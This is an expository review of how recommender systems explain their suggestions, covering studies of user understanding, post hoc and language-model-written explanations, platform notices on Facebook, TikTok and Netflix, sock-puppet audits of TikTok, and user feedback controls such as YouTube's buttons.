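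In *When knowing more means doing less*, Chung (2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 and measured their awareness and knowledge of social media algorithms. They averaged 3.99 on a five-point scale. People with higher scores had less confidence that social media content was accurate and balanced, and were less willing to correct misinformation, for example by warning others about it or reporting it to the platform. Chung suggests that they may have become cynical and come to believe that individual effort makes no difference.

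The link with correcting misinformation was weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so differences in knowledge would account for only about 5 percent of the differences in willingness to act. Chung also reports that more knowledgeable people were less willing to engage with opposing views, but this result is less certain. The simple correlation was −0.08 and not statistically significant, and the negative link appeared only in a larger model that estimated several relationships at once.

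Chung cautions that the survey cannot show that knowledge caused disengagement. Participants answered only once, about what they intended to do, and the survey did not measure cynicism. The scale includes questions about ethics and companies' motives for using algorithms, so a high score may partly reflect existing distrust of platforms.

The survey and the Facebook study also had conflicting results on whether people learn from using social media often. In Illinois, participants who knew about the filter opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with about 7 times for the others. In Chung's survey, the more often people used social media, the lower they scored. Chung suggests that people who grew up with feeds may take them for granted. The two studies also measured different things, and people who use social media often may notice that a feed leaves posts out without learning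 how it chooses.

Neither result shows whether knowledge helps people get better recommendations. An experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a music recommender, which Ngo and colleagues summarise, provides more direct evidence. Participants whose mental models became more accurate while they used the system were more efficient at controlling its recommendations and more satisfied with the results. They had learned how one particular system worked and could use that knowledge immediately, whereas Chung's questions were about social media algorithms in general.

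## Do explanations improve users' understanding, and do users notice when they are false?

People who came to understand Kulesza's music recommender could control it more efficiently. A service can try to help users understand its recommender by giving a reason for each recommendation. But the reason may be incomplete or false, and users can rarely check it.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a service wants to explain why it recommended film D to Ana, the user in the earlier worked example. It could write any of these:

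| Kind of explanation | What Ana might read | What the service needs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | "People with ratings like yours enjoyed this film" | Her neighbours' ratings |
| Similar items | "Because you liked film A" | A table of films that attract similar ratings |
| Item features | "A crime drama by a director you like" | Facts about the films she has rated |
| What if | "Without your rating of film A, we would not have recommended this" | A second calculation that leaves out her rating |

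In *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira point out that simple recommenders provide their own explanations, whether they compare users, items or features. With matrix factorisation and neural networks, someone has to construct the explanation.

A "what if" explanation takes more work. If we delete Ana's rating of film A and repeat the user-based calculation, the prediction for film D falls from 4.4 to 2.8. Without her rating of film B, it would be 4.0, and without her rating of film C, which she disliked, it would rise to 4.8. Ana can see from these figures which of her ratings mattered most, without learning anything about Ben, Cara or Dev. But one point of the fall to 2.8 comes from her lower average, which reduces all her predictions equally, so film D might stay near the top of her list. The service would have to recalculate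 the whole list before it could truthfully show her the sentence in the table.

### What explanations are for

Researchers often use Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff's list of aims for explanations. Explanations can provide transparency (showing how the system works) and scrutability (letting users tell the system that it is wrong). They can also increase trust, persuade people to accept a recommendation, help them make good decisions, help them decide quickly, or make the system more satisfying to use. According to *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, these aims can be incompatible, so researchers should state which one they are measuring.

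Ana's recommendation shows how they conflict. Suppose film D lasts three hours and is very violent. The most persuasive explanation might leave this out and say only that someone whose taste matches hers perfectly gave it 5 stars. That person is Ben, but the perfect match is based on only three films. A full account of what each neighbour's rating contributed would be more transparent, but it would take longer to read.

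Neither explanation would warn Ana about the length or the violence, which she needs to know to make a good decision. An explanation that included a warning might put her off, so it would be less persuasive. The "what if" figures would be best for scrutability. If her brother had rated film A on her account, she could use them to see which rating to delete. If the service told her that it had compared her with only three people, she might, with good reason, trust the prediction less.

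*Justification vs. Transparency* (2023) distinguishes two things that people often call an explanation. Transparency means showing at least part of the reasoning that produced the recommendation. A justification is a reason the item might suit the user, whether or not the system used that reason. "It has a director you like" could be a good justification for film D, even though the system that chose it had no information about directors.

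### The first experiments

One of the earliest experiments with collaborative filtering measured how persuasive explanations were. In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation by asking participants how likely they were to go to see the film. *The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) summarises the results. A histogram of other users' ratings was the most convincing explanation. People also responded well to explanations that cited the system's past accuracy, similar films they had already rated, or features such as a favourite actress. Some displays, including correlations, were hard to understand and made people less willing to accept the recommendation.

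These results identify the displays that persuade people to follow a recommendation, but they don't show whether people understood the system any better. A histogram of Ana's neighbours' ratings would have one bar at 5, one at 4 and one at 2. She would naturally take the 2 as evidence against the film, but it came from Cara and raised the prediction. Cramer and colleagues also cite Bilgic and Mooney's (2005) warning that explanations should help people judge a recommendation accurately, not merely promote it.

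In 2002, Sinha and Swearingen studied five music recommenders and found that people liked recommendations more, and felt more confident about them, when they thought they understood why the system had made them. It is unclear which caused which. A listener offered a song by a favourite band will probably like it and will easily see why it was recommended, even if the system explains nothing. The study also relied on participants' own sense of understanding, which may have been mistaken.

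Cramer and colleagues tested whether people's understanding was correct. Sixty people used a system that recommended works from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, and each chose six works for a short talk about their own taste in art. The system gave 22 of them no reasons for its recommendations. Another 19 could click on "why?" below a recommendation to see which properties, such as the artist or theme, it shared with works they had rated highly. The remaining 19 saw the system's confidence as a percentage.

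The researchers asked participants how the system worked and scored how many statements were correct for 21 people from the first two groups. The median score was 9.50 for those with access to reasons and 7.14 for those without, apparently out of 10. People with access to reasons also picked more of the system's recommendations for their talk, typically two of the six instead of one. The percentage did not make people feel that they understood the system better, and it did not significantly affect how many recommendations they picked.

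How well the 21 people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation (0.005) with how well they actually understood it. With a group this small, the test could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people whether an explanation helped them understand, including the recent experiments with language models described below.

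The reasons did not significantly increase trust in the system, and participants were no more willing to let it choose for them in future. By contrast, an experiment by Wang and Benbasat (2007), which Cramer and colleagues also summarise, found that when a shop's digital camera adviser explained how it had reached its recommendation, people believed more in its competence and goodwill. One possible reason is that shoppers may suspect a shop of pushing certain products, whereas a museum has less to gain by misleading its visitors.

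The Rijksmuseum experiment has two limits. Its system was content-based, so people could check a reason such as "Rembrandt" by looking at the picture. The results also apply only to people who read explanations, because the researchers excluded anyone in the "why?" group who never used the link. Many people might not use such a link. When Shmaryahu and colleagues hid film explanations behind a button, participants clicked it for only 24 percent of the recommendations. When the first few words were visible, they opened the rest for 14 percent.

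### How a plausible reason can be false

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the recommendation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after the system has chosen what to recommend. It may be faithful, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

Shmaryahu and colleagues describe a simple version of such a procedure. A complex model picks a film, and several simple recommenders score that film for the same person. If one of the scores is high enough, the service shows that recommender's explanation. Both systems favor the film, but they may do so for different reasons.

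Suppose films A and D have the same director. A simple content-based recommender would give D a high score for Ana, and the service could tell her that it recommended D because she had liked another film by that director. Ana could confirm who directed both films and remember liking A, but the stated reason would still be false. The service would have made the same prediction if D had a different director, whereas a low rating from Ben would probably have kept D off her list.

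The example also shows why such errors are hard to notice. Ana can check every fact in the sentence except the causal claim, and to check that she would have to change the inputs and run the recommender again.

Another common method fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for cases close to the one being explained, and takes the reason from the simple model. Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux warn in *Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations* that the simple model may capture the complex model's general behaviour instead of the particular prediction. For example, if genre usually separates the films a service recommends to similar people from the rest, the service might tell someone that it recommended a film for its genre, even if that film was an exception.

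### Do people want the real reason?

Shmaryahu and colleagues tested their procedure on 207 people, mostly engineering students. The complex models were matrix factorisation and a neural network. The simple methods supplied reasons such as shared actors, similar plot descriptions or the choices of people who had watched the same films. When no method had a good enough reason, participants saw "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you."

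That sentence contains no reason, but participants rated it 3.66 out of 5 on average. The best-rated explanation, that many people who liked a film the participant had watched also liked this one, averaged 3.83. The lowest-rated, that the film was popular, averaged 3.26. Manderlier and colleagues mention an older finding from psychology that people are more likely to comply with a request if given a reason, even a trivial one. Something similar may happen with recommendations.

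In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said an explanation should above all be easy to understand, but also accurate, convincing and short. The only listed property they did not consider important was a full account of the mechanism. This is a good argument for short explanations but a weaker one for post hoc explanations, because participants wanted accuracy, and the instructions had not mentioned explanations or said that they came from a separate system.

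The paper also reports a "fidelity" of 65 percent, meaning that at least one simple method other than popularity could supply a reason for 65 percent of the recommendations. This figure does not measure how often that reason was the one the complex model had used.

The reasons did, however, contain some useful information. Participants gave higher ratings to films for which a simple method had a reason, even when they never saw the reason. The averages ranged from 4.27 to 4.73, depending on the method, compared with 3.55 for films to which no method applied. This may be partly because the neural network made better recommendations than the matrix factorisation, and the simple methods could explain more of the neural network's recommendations. A film may also be a safer choice when two different systems agree on it. If so, a post hoc reason could help people choose well even if it does not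 describe how the system chose.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models make it much easier to produce fluent explanations. Some earlier research trained them to imitate customer reviews, assuming that a review explains why a person likes something. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object in *FIRE* that a review expresses a customer's opinion and may have no connection to the recommender's calculation. Their examples of generated explanations include "the pool is nice" for a hotel and "i'm not a big fan of the store" for a business on the review site Yelp.

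The usual automatic scores do not catch the problem, because they compare the generated text with a real review rather than with the system's reasons for recommending the hotel. In two examples from Sani and colleagues, a good paraphrase of a sentence about a rooftop view at sunset scored zero for shared wording, while "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I" scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning to the sentence it scrambled.

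Manderlier and colleagues instead gave a language model information from the recommender itself. They used the readable factor model described earlier, in which each person is a mixture of user types. At a Belgian university, 440 students and staff each rated ten films, and 326 of them then judged three recommendations each. One group received no explanation. The language model wrote explanations for the other three groups, using the user types and their weights for one, films the person had liked for another, and both for the last.

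Participants then rated their agreement with several statements. When the explanation mentioned films they had liked, they agreed more strongly that it helped them understand both why they had received the film and how the system worked in general, even though the recommender did not use those films directly. The differences were small, and the typical answer in every group was 4 out of 5.

The experiment does not show that people prefer a false explanation to a true one, because the explanations based on user types left out the information that would have made them transparent. The language model started from the right information, but the researchers instructed it not to mention matrix factorisation or the weights, and to "spark curiosity and interest". One explanation suggested *Forrest Gump* because it "blends an epic and emotional story" with historical moments, deep characters and surprising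 twists. A reader could not tell from this that the system used types at all. Several participants complained that such explanations could apply to any film or any user.

The explanations were also incomplete, because none of the examples mention that chance helped decide which films each person got. To vary the recommendations, Manderlier and colleagues drew each person's three films at random from up to 20 with high predicted ratings, giving somewhat better odds to films with higher predictions. This increased the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95 out of 100.

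Participants who received the combined explanations, which gave more information, were less satisfied than those who received either other kind. Some could not see the connection between the recommended film and the ones it supposedly resembled. None of the explanations significantly changed how appealing people found the recommended films.

### A test with invented reasons

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) deliberately included explanations that could not be factual. Its recommender searches a network that links users to films, and films to actors, genres and other features. It might go from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user has watched, then to the genre "drama", and then to *Dark Water*, another drama. Because the system records this path, researchers know the basis for each recommendation.

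A language model then wrote explanations under several conditions. In one, it received the path. In others, it received films the user had watched but not the path. In another, it received only the recommended film's title, with instructions to write for someone without technical knowledge and to make the system more transparent. Given no facts about the user in that condition, it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other language models did the same.

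Each of 216 people rated eight explanations from one condition, on statements about satisfaction, transparency, persuasion and other qualities. Fourteen language models rated the explanations on the same statements. The table shows the average scores out of 5:

| What the writing model received besides the title | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to write for a lay reader and aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
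| The same instructions and the user's films | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The user's films and an instruction to write for a lay reader | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The user's films | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path the recommender had followed | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest average rating to explanations that could not contain any true information about the user or the recommender. Both people and language models gave the lowest rating to the only condition based on the path. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models reliably detect non-factual explanations.

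Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers did not ask anyone to identify false statements. They inferred from the ratings that participants had missed them. The participants were also judging recommendations for other people, so they could not compare an invented preference with their own. Someone who hates horror films would probably notice an explanation that said they love horror. Wardatzky and colleagues acknowledge that people may spot errors more easily in their own recommendations.

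Length may also explain part of the result. The explanations based on the path were the shortest, at about 28 words and usually one sentence. Across the experiment, people gave higher ratings to longer texts and to texts that were harder to read. The true reason can also sound weak, while a language model that isn't given the path can invent one that sounds better. For example, "You watched *Interstellar*, and this is also a drama" describes the path accurately but is a weak reason to watch *Dark Water*.

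Of the six statements, people agreed most strongly that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations, with an average of 3.78. This is troubling even with the limits described above, because most of the explanations could not have helped much. The model that wrote them had no information about how the system had made its choice. The ratings for this statement were also correlated with those for persuasion and recommendation quality, which suggests that people rated any explanation they liked as useful.

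Using language models as judges would not solve the problem, because their ratings of recommendation quality varied with the explanation even when the films and users were the same. DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across conditions. A company that let language models choose between explanations could unintentionally select the more convincing ones over the accurate ones.

Language models can also write explanations from the factors that influenced a prediction. Sani and colleagues propose a system that first extracts customers' needs and the features of hotels, films or businesses from reviews. A separate model uses these to predict whether a person's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative. A standard technique called SHAP then divides the credit for the prediction among the needs and features, and a language model turns the most influential ones into a sentence.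 A guest might read that a hotel should suit them because it has a good gym and they care about exercise.

This approach connects the sentence to a calculation, but it explains a recommender built for the purpose, so Ana could not use it to find out why an existing collaborative system had chosen film D. It also needs written reviews, and the language model could still add a claim of its own in the last step. Sani and colleagues treat a match between an explanation's tone and the predicted rating as a sign of faithfulness. That is a sensible minimum, but an invented reason can also have the right tone.

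### Is a simple reason good enough?

There are good reasons to give users short explanations, even post hoc ones. Everyday explanations are selective, and someone who recommends a restaurant to a friend does not list everything that influenced the choice. A complete account of a factor model would involve the behaviour of hundreds of thousands of strangers, and Cramer and colleagues cite earlier work warning that full technical detail can alienate ordinary users. Shmaryahu and colleagues argue that post hoc reasons work even when a company cannot reveal its model, and that a reasonable explanation can preserve trust when a recommendation is bad. Someone choosing a film for the evening may find it more useful to know that it shares a director with a film they liked than to know which neighbours led to the recommendation.

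This defence is convincing for explanations that are incomplete. In the television example, "Because you watched *Hell's Kitchen*" named a small but real part of the calculation. The argument that real explanations are selective does not cover an explanation that names a factor the system never used. The argument about trust can even count against such explanations. Cramer and colleagues describe research in which explaining why an automated tool might make errors increased people's trust in it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

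False explanations do the most harm when people act on them. In the Rijksmuseum experiment, some participants saw from the explanations that their high ratings of Asian art were bringing them more of it. They wanted variety, so they rated some Asian works lower than they otherwise would have. This was sensible because the system did use the themes in the explanation.

Suppose Ana tries the same thing after reading that the service recommended film D because of its director. She is tired of that director, so she lowers her rating of film A from 5 to 3. The prediction for film D falls from 4.4 to 3.8, as she hoped, but only because her average rating has fallen by 0.67, from 3 to 2.33, which lowers the predictions for all other films by the same amount. Film D is now 1.5 points above her average, up from 1.4, so her neighbours' support for the film she wanted to avoid has become slightly stronger.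 The change also reduces Dev's similarity to her from 0.5 to zero, so her other recommendations will change for reasons that have nothing to do with the director.

A service could avoid misleading the user by changing a few words. "This film has the same director as film A, which you liked" is as short as the post hoc explanation and as useful for choosing a film. It is also true, because it does not give the director as the reason for the recommendation. If the service keeps "because", it should be able to show that the recommendation would have been less likely without the reason it gives.

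## How accurate and checkable are the explanations platforms give?

Only the company that runs a platform can know what produced a recommendation, so outsiders have to test its explanations indirectly. Most of these explanations are short notices about single items, but platforms also label rows of recommendations and publish help pages about the whole system.

### What users can read

In 2019, Facebook added "Why am I seeing this post?" to the menu on each News Feed post. According to *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019), this was the first time the company had explained its ranking inside the app. Users could see whether a post came from a friend, group or page they had chosen, and which of their habits generally most influenced the order of posts. One notice, quoted by Netimperative (2019), read "You've commented on posts with photos more than other media types." Another, reported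 by Social Media Today, read "You're a member of Woofers and Puppers".

TikTok introduced a similar feature, "Why this video", in December 2022, which users open by tapping a question mark in the share panel. A reporter for the news site dot.LA tried it for about ten days. For a Christmas sangria recipe, the reasons given were "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The reporter often sent recipes to friends, so the first reason was plausible, but "similar" could also have referred to the Christmas song in the video.

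Netflix labels some rows "Because you watched", followed by a title. *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), a paper by the company's staff, says row labels are meant to make each row's theme clear to members.

| Notice | What users can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a member of Woofers and Puppers" | Their list of groups | That membership moved this post up |
| "You shared similar videos" | Whether they have shared any videos | Which videos count as similar |
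| "This video is popular in your country" | The total number of likes | How many came from their country |
| "Because you watched" a certain film | Their viewing history | What connects the two films |

Social Media Today also pointed out that TikTok said in the panel only that the reasons "may include" those listed, so the main reason could be something else. Some videos had no explanation at all, including one that the dot.LA reporter was especially curious about, a Washington state agency's video of an obscure fish.

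Few of these notices mention other people's behaviour. Facebook came closest in 2021, when it extended its notices to some posts from accounts the user didn't follow. *More Control and Context in News Feed* (Sethuraman, 2021) lists "related engagement" among the possible reasons, meaning that other people who interacted with the post had also interacted with the same group, page or post as the user. This is a fair, plain description of collaborative filtering.

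By contrast, TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) lists as reasons the user's own actions, the accounts they follow or might follow, and what is recent or popular in their region. Netsafe's leaflet for users, *Control your scroll on TikTok*, adds "Content enjoyed by others with shared interests". Someone who read only the notices could easily conclude that strangers affect the feed only by making videos popular.

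Platforms are more open about this on their help pages. Netflix tells members that it considers their activity, "other members with similar tastes and preferences", and information about the titles. Of the ten Netflix users in the interviews described earlier, the four who thought the company compared both items and users were therefore closest to its account. Netflix also says its system does not use demographic information such as age or gender, though, like the fashion recommender, it could still pick up demographic patterns from behaviour.

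Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes longer descriptions called system cards. When it released the first 22 in 2023, Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed* predicted that most users would probably not see them. Meta acknowledged in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that not everyone will find information published on a website, and partly addressed this by extending its in-app notices to Reels, its short videos, and to Instagram's Explore page. It also warned that it could safely disclose only a limited amount about how it demotes low-quality content.

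Some platforms still seem to leave recommendations unexplained. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) reports that X explained only its advertisements and Instagram did not explain recommended reels. The Instagram finding conflicts with Meta's announcement, perhaps because platforms offer different features in different countries or to different accounts.

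Meta's current *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* card, updated in June 2026, lists predictions, such as how likely a person is to turn on a video's sound, and signals behind each one, including how many other people turned on the sound. Some entries, such as "The ratio of engagement counter to vpvd", which the card does not define, would mean little to most readers. The card also does not show readers the values for their own accounts or explain why they received a particular post.

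### Testing notices with scripted accounts

Outsiders cannot easily check a notice about someone's past behaviour, because they do not know everything that person did. Researchers solve this problem by running sock-puppet accounts with scripted behaviour. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used five such accounts to study TikTok's recommendations. One skipped every video, another watched every video to the end, and a third had an even chance of doing either. The other two also had an even chance of liking each video and of following its creator. Each account went through 1,000 videos.

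Researchers test a platform's explanations by recording the one given for each video and comparing it with what the account had done. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) did this on TikTok in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. Some of their accounts did not engage with videos, while others liked them, shared them or followed their creators.

TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of its recommended videos, although the account had never commented on anything. The reason was therefore false however "similar" is defined. This is a more basic error than giving the wrong cause for a recommendation, because TikTok misstated the account's activity.

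Mousavi and colleagues found that many other notices were incompatible with the account's behaviour and that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". These findings would fit a system that fills in stock phrases without using the account's record, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the notices alone.

A person who never comments would probably notice that the explanation is wrong, but someone who comments occasionally would have no reason to doubt it, even if TikTok had no better basis for giving it.

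An audit of this kind can prove that a notice is false but not that it is true. For example, a scripted account that likes every second video will soon have liked something similar to almost any new video, so "you liked similar videos" will nearly always fit its record, whether or not the likes affected the recommendation. The share of notices that contradict the record is therefore a minimum for the share that are wrong. To find out whether liking matters, researchers need to compare two accounts that behave identically except that only one likes videos.

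The audit appeared in May 2024, and TikTok may have corrected its notices since then. There appears to be no newer test of whether the notices are true. Later audits have concentrated on the recommendations themselves. For example, *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether TikTok recommends more and more similar videos once an account shows an interest, and *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) examines feeds on divisive subjects.

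### Finding a notice and checking it

Even an accurate notice is of little use if people do not find it. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 "transparency cues" from the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. These cues were labels, notices, settings and linked pages that explained a decision by the platform or let users respond to it. For each cue, they recorded the steps needed to reach it, whether it appeared beside the content, whether it linked to something users could inspect, such as a history or a public archive, and whether it offered a way to contest the decision.

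| What the cue was about | Number of cues | Beside the content | Something to inspect | A way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and similar decisions | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Cues about recommendations were the most numerous but the least likely to appear beside the content or to give users anything to inspect. Guo and Wei suggest that advertising cues do better partly because platforms already have established labels and public archives for ads. Only two of the 114 recommendation cues offered a way to contest the decision, partly because a recommendation is harder to appeal than the removal of a post, which the author can ask the platform to reverse.

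Cues in menus and information panels typically took two actions to reach, those in settings took four, and those in documentation took five. Two taps is little effort for one puzzling video, but someone who watches 100 short videos in an evening would need 200 taps to read the cue for each. Guo and Wei call this pattern "compliance by displacement": a platform can technically provide an explanation while putting it where few people will look.

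The phrase may suggest intent, which the study did not test. A company might also want to keep its screen uncluttered. The film experiment described earlier suggests that people might not read explanations even if they were closer to the content.

The percentages describe the cues collected, not how often users see them. A label on every advertisement could count once, and so could a page deep in the settings that hardly anyone opens. Guo and Wei treat the figures as a snapshot because platforms constantly change their apps. They did not test whether the notices were true, and a false notice beside a video would have counted as visible.

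However, their idea of giving users something to inspect would help catch errors like TikTok's. If "You commented on similar videos" linked to those comments, users who had made none would see an empty list, and the rest could judge whether the videos were similar. The link still wouldn't prove that the comments caused the recommendation.

### How people judge the notices

Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, showed 120 people short scenarios containing explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants rated how clear, understandable and useful for taking action the explanations were, and how much trust, satisfaction and scepticism they felt. Those who knew more about algorithms gave more favourable ratings, and ratings varied more with this knowledge than with the platform or style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied with the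 explanations, but many doubted that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

People can reasonably find a sentence clear and still doubt that it is complete, though Alam and colleagues call this combination paradoxical. The notice about comments, for example, was clear but false. Like many of the laboratory studies, the experiment measured only people's impressions.

The researchers conclude that users need both better design and more knowledge of algorithms to interpret explanations. The result is consistent with this, but the experiment did not teach anyone about algorithms, so other differences between participants may explain their ratings. Knowledge also helps little when a notice is as vague as "you shared similar videos", because even an expert could not tell which videos TikTok meant.

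### Why audit results expire

Users cannot verify most notices themselves, so they depend on audits, which have proved hard to repeat. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce two earlier studies of what influences TikTok's recommendations, one by Vombatkere and colleagues and the other by Boeker and Urman (2022), *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*.

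The new audit ran in January and February 2025. It used pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as their location, how long they watched certain videos, or whether they liked videos or followed creators. Each account was to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Some results differed sharply from the earlier ones:

| Question | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
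| Which action affects the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | About 10% |
| Does watching beyond three quarters of a video matter? | Not significantly | Yes, especially when an account watches it four times over |
| How many videos match the account's interests? | 30 to 50% | About 36% |

Mosnar and colleagues could not say how much of this was due to changes at TikTok. The platform's algorithm may have changed, but the videos on it had changed too, and the earlier teams had not released the recommendations their accounts received. One team's published code was incomplete, and the link to the other's did not work. In some of the earlier tests, accounts had also spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching other videos, which could have hidden the effect of watching.

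How much location appeared to affect feeds also depended on how similarity was measured. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, they are 20 percent similar by one common measure. A more lenient measure counts any shared hashtag as a full match, which makes them 100 percent similar. By the strict measure, feeds were many times less similar between accounts in different countries than between accounts in the same country. By the lenient measure, similarity was about 65 percent for accounts in different countries and 80 to 90 percent for accounts in the same country.

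TikTok's recommender may never have received some of the likes and follows that the 2025 audit was testing. The researchers requested their accounts' records from TikTok under the EU's data protection law, which lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them. The viewing histories matched the accounts' activity almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. If the recommender didn't receive them, the finding that watching matters more than following may apply only to the website, or may not reflect how the recommender weights these actions at all.

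Missing records could also distort an audit of notices. If TikTok failed to register an account's likes, the absence of "you liked similar videos" would not be an error in the notice. But missing records cannot explain the result about comments, because they cannot make an account appear to have commented.

Random variation is another difficulty, since even identical accounts now receive very different feeds. A difference between two accounts' feeds is therefore weak evidence that a particular action caused it. Researchers must first measure how much the feeds of identical accounts differ, and they may need many accounts to detect a small effect.

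TikTok also tries to remove automated accounts, which is sensible protection against manipulation but makes audits harder. It banned five of the 2025 study's accounts while the study was running and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit. Faulty proxy servers, which are meant to make an account appear to be in a particular country, may have caused some of the bans. The 2026 audit of divisive subjects used proxies with home internet addresses and a setup already tested against several bot detectors. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the mobile app instead of the website, which is technically harder but closer to how most people use TikTok.

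*Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, by the Slovak institute KInIT, calls for continuous audits that cover several platforms and imitate real users more closely. Auditing recommendations this way would take considerable effort. Mosnar and colleagues, who work at KInIT, spent about nine person-months on their replication and had to revise their software several times because TikTok's website kept changing.

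Some notices would be much easier to monitor. To check whether TikTok still makes the error about comments, researchers could run a few accounts that never comment and count how often TikTok says they did. This would not require a measure of similarity or a matched pair of accounts.

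## Can users inspect and correct what the system has inferred?

A person who never comments can tell that TikTok's notice about their comments is wrong, but the notice gives them no way to correct it. Platforms offer other ways to give feedback, such as a "Not interested" button for a single video or an editable list of inferred interests. These controls can improve recommendations only if people know something about their own taste that the system has not inferred from their behaviour.

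### What people know about their own taste

There are reasons to doubt that users know their own tastes better than the system does. *You Know What You Will Like* cites an experiment in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself. Collaborative filtering also uses other people's reactions to predict what someone will like. The opposing view goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances and stays scattered among individuals. For example, the interaction matrix doesn't record that a MovieLens member loves a director's earlier films if she hasn't rated them, or that she found the trailer dull.

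The study tests both views on members' guesses about films they said they had not seen. Members made 26,020 such guesses, and 277 members went on to rate the film at least a day later, in 551 cases. The researchers compared these guesses with the site's own predictions and with those of two models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. A third model combined all the machine predictions with facts such as the film's age and the number of ratings the member had given.

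| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films in the right order | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% | 0.61 |
| MovieLens prediction | 0.34 | 56% | 0.84 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 64% | 0.73 |
| Item-based neighbours | 0.56 | 67% | 0.73 |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 66% | 0.72 |

The members clearly predicted their own ratings better than any of the machines did. They clearly beat only MovieLens at putting each member's films in order. Their results did not differ significantly from those of the trained models, because only 77 members had rated at least two films differently, and chance could produce a gap of 5 to 8 points in a group that small. Order matters more than exact ratings in a list of recommendations, so the study does not show that people would rank films better than a well-built recommender.

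The study does show that members have information the recommender lacks. Adding a member's guess about a film to the combined model's inputs reduced the average squared error by 26 percent. Adding summaries of the member's earlier guesses about other films made no detectable difference. The members' extra knowledge seems to have been specific to each film, so a platform could not learn it once and reuse it.

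The advantage disappeared where the algorithms had plenty of data. In 238 cases, members guessed about a film they had apparently forgotten but had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorisation and 0.73 for the neighbour method. Most of these films were older and popular, and the members were among the site's most active. The ratings existed before the guesses and could not have been influenced by them, so the correlation also shows that the guesses contain real information about taste.

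The main comparison covers only 2 percent of the guesses, and members were far more likely to rate films they expected to love. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating, and the members still did better. A bigger practical obstacle is that few people want to answer. MovieLens showed its question 3.0 million times, and members ignored it 98.8 percent of the time. Most platforms instead wait for users to object to something.

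### Buttons on YouTube

A "Not interested" button is easy to press, but what the press means is ambiguous. Someone who presses it on a clip from a cooking contest may be tired of cooking, of contests, of the presenter or only of that clip. The system has to generalise from the one clip, and the user does not see how it does so.

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit linked to the Firefox browser, published a test of such buttons on YouTube. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the extension randomly assigned people to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, and in a control group it sent nothing. The researchers then looked for later recommendations that resembled a rejected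 video. Assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Similar recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that an early version of the model selected for the assistants to check, so they can be used to compare the signals but not to estimate how often unwanted videos appear overall. In the control group, only about 2.3 percent of later recommendations resembled a given rejected video. But a few repeats can be very noticeable. After one participant removed "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from the watch history, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with the same formula over the next three months, and it recommended the rejected video again.

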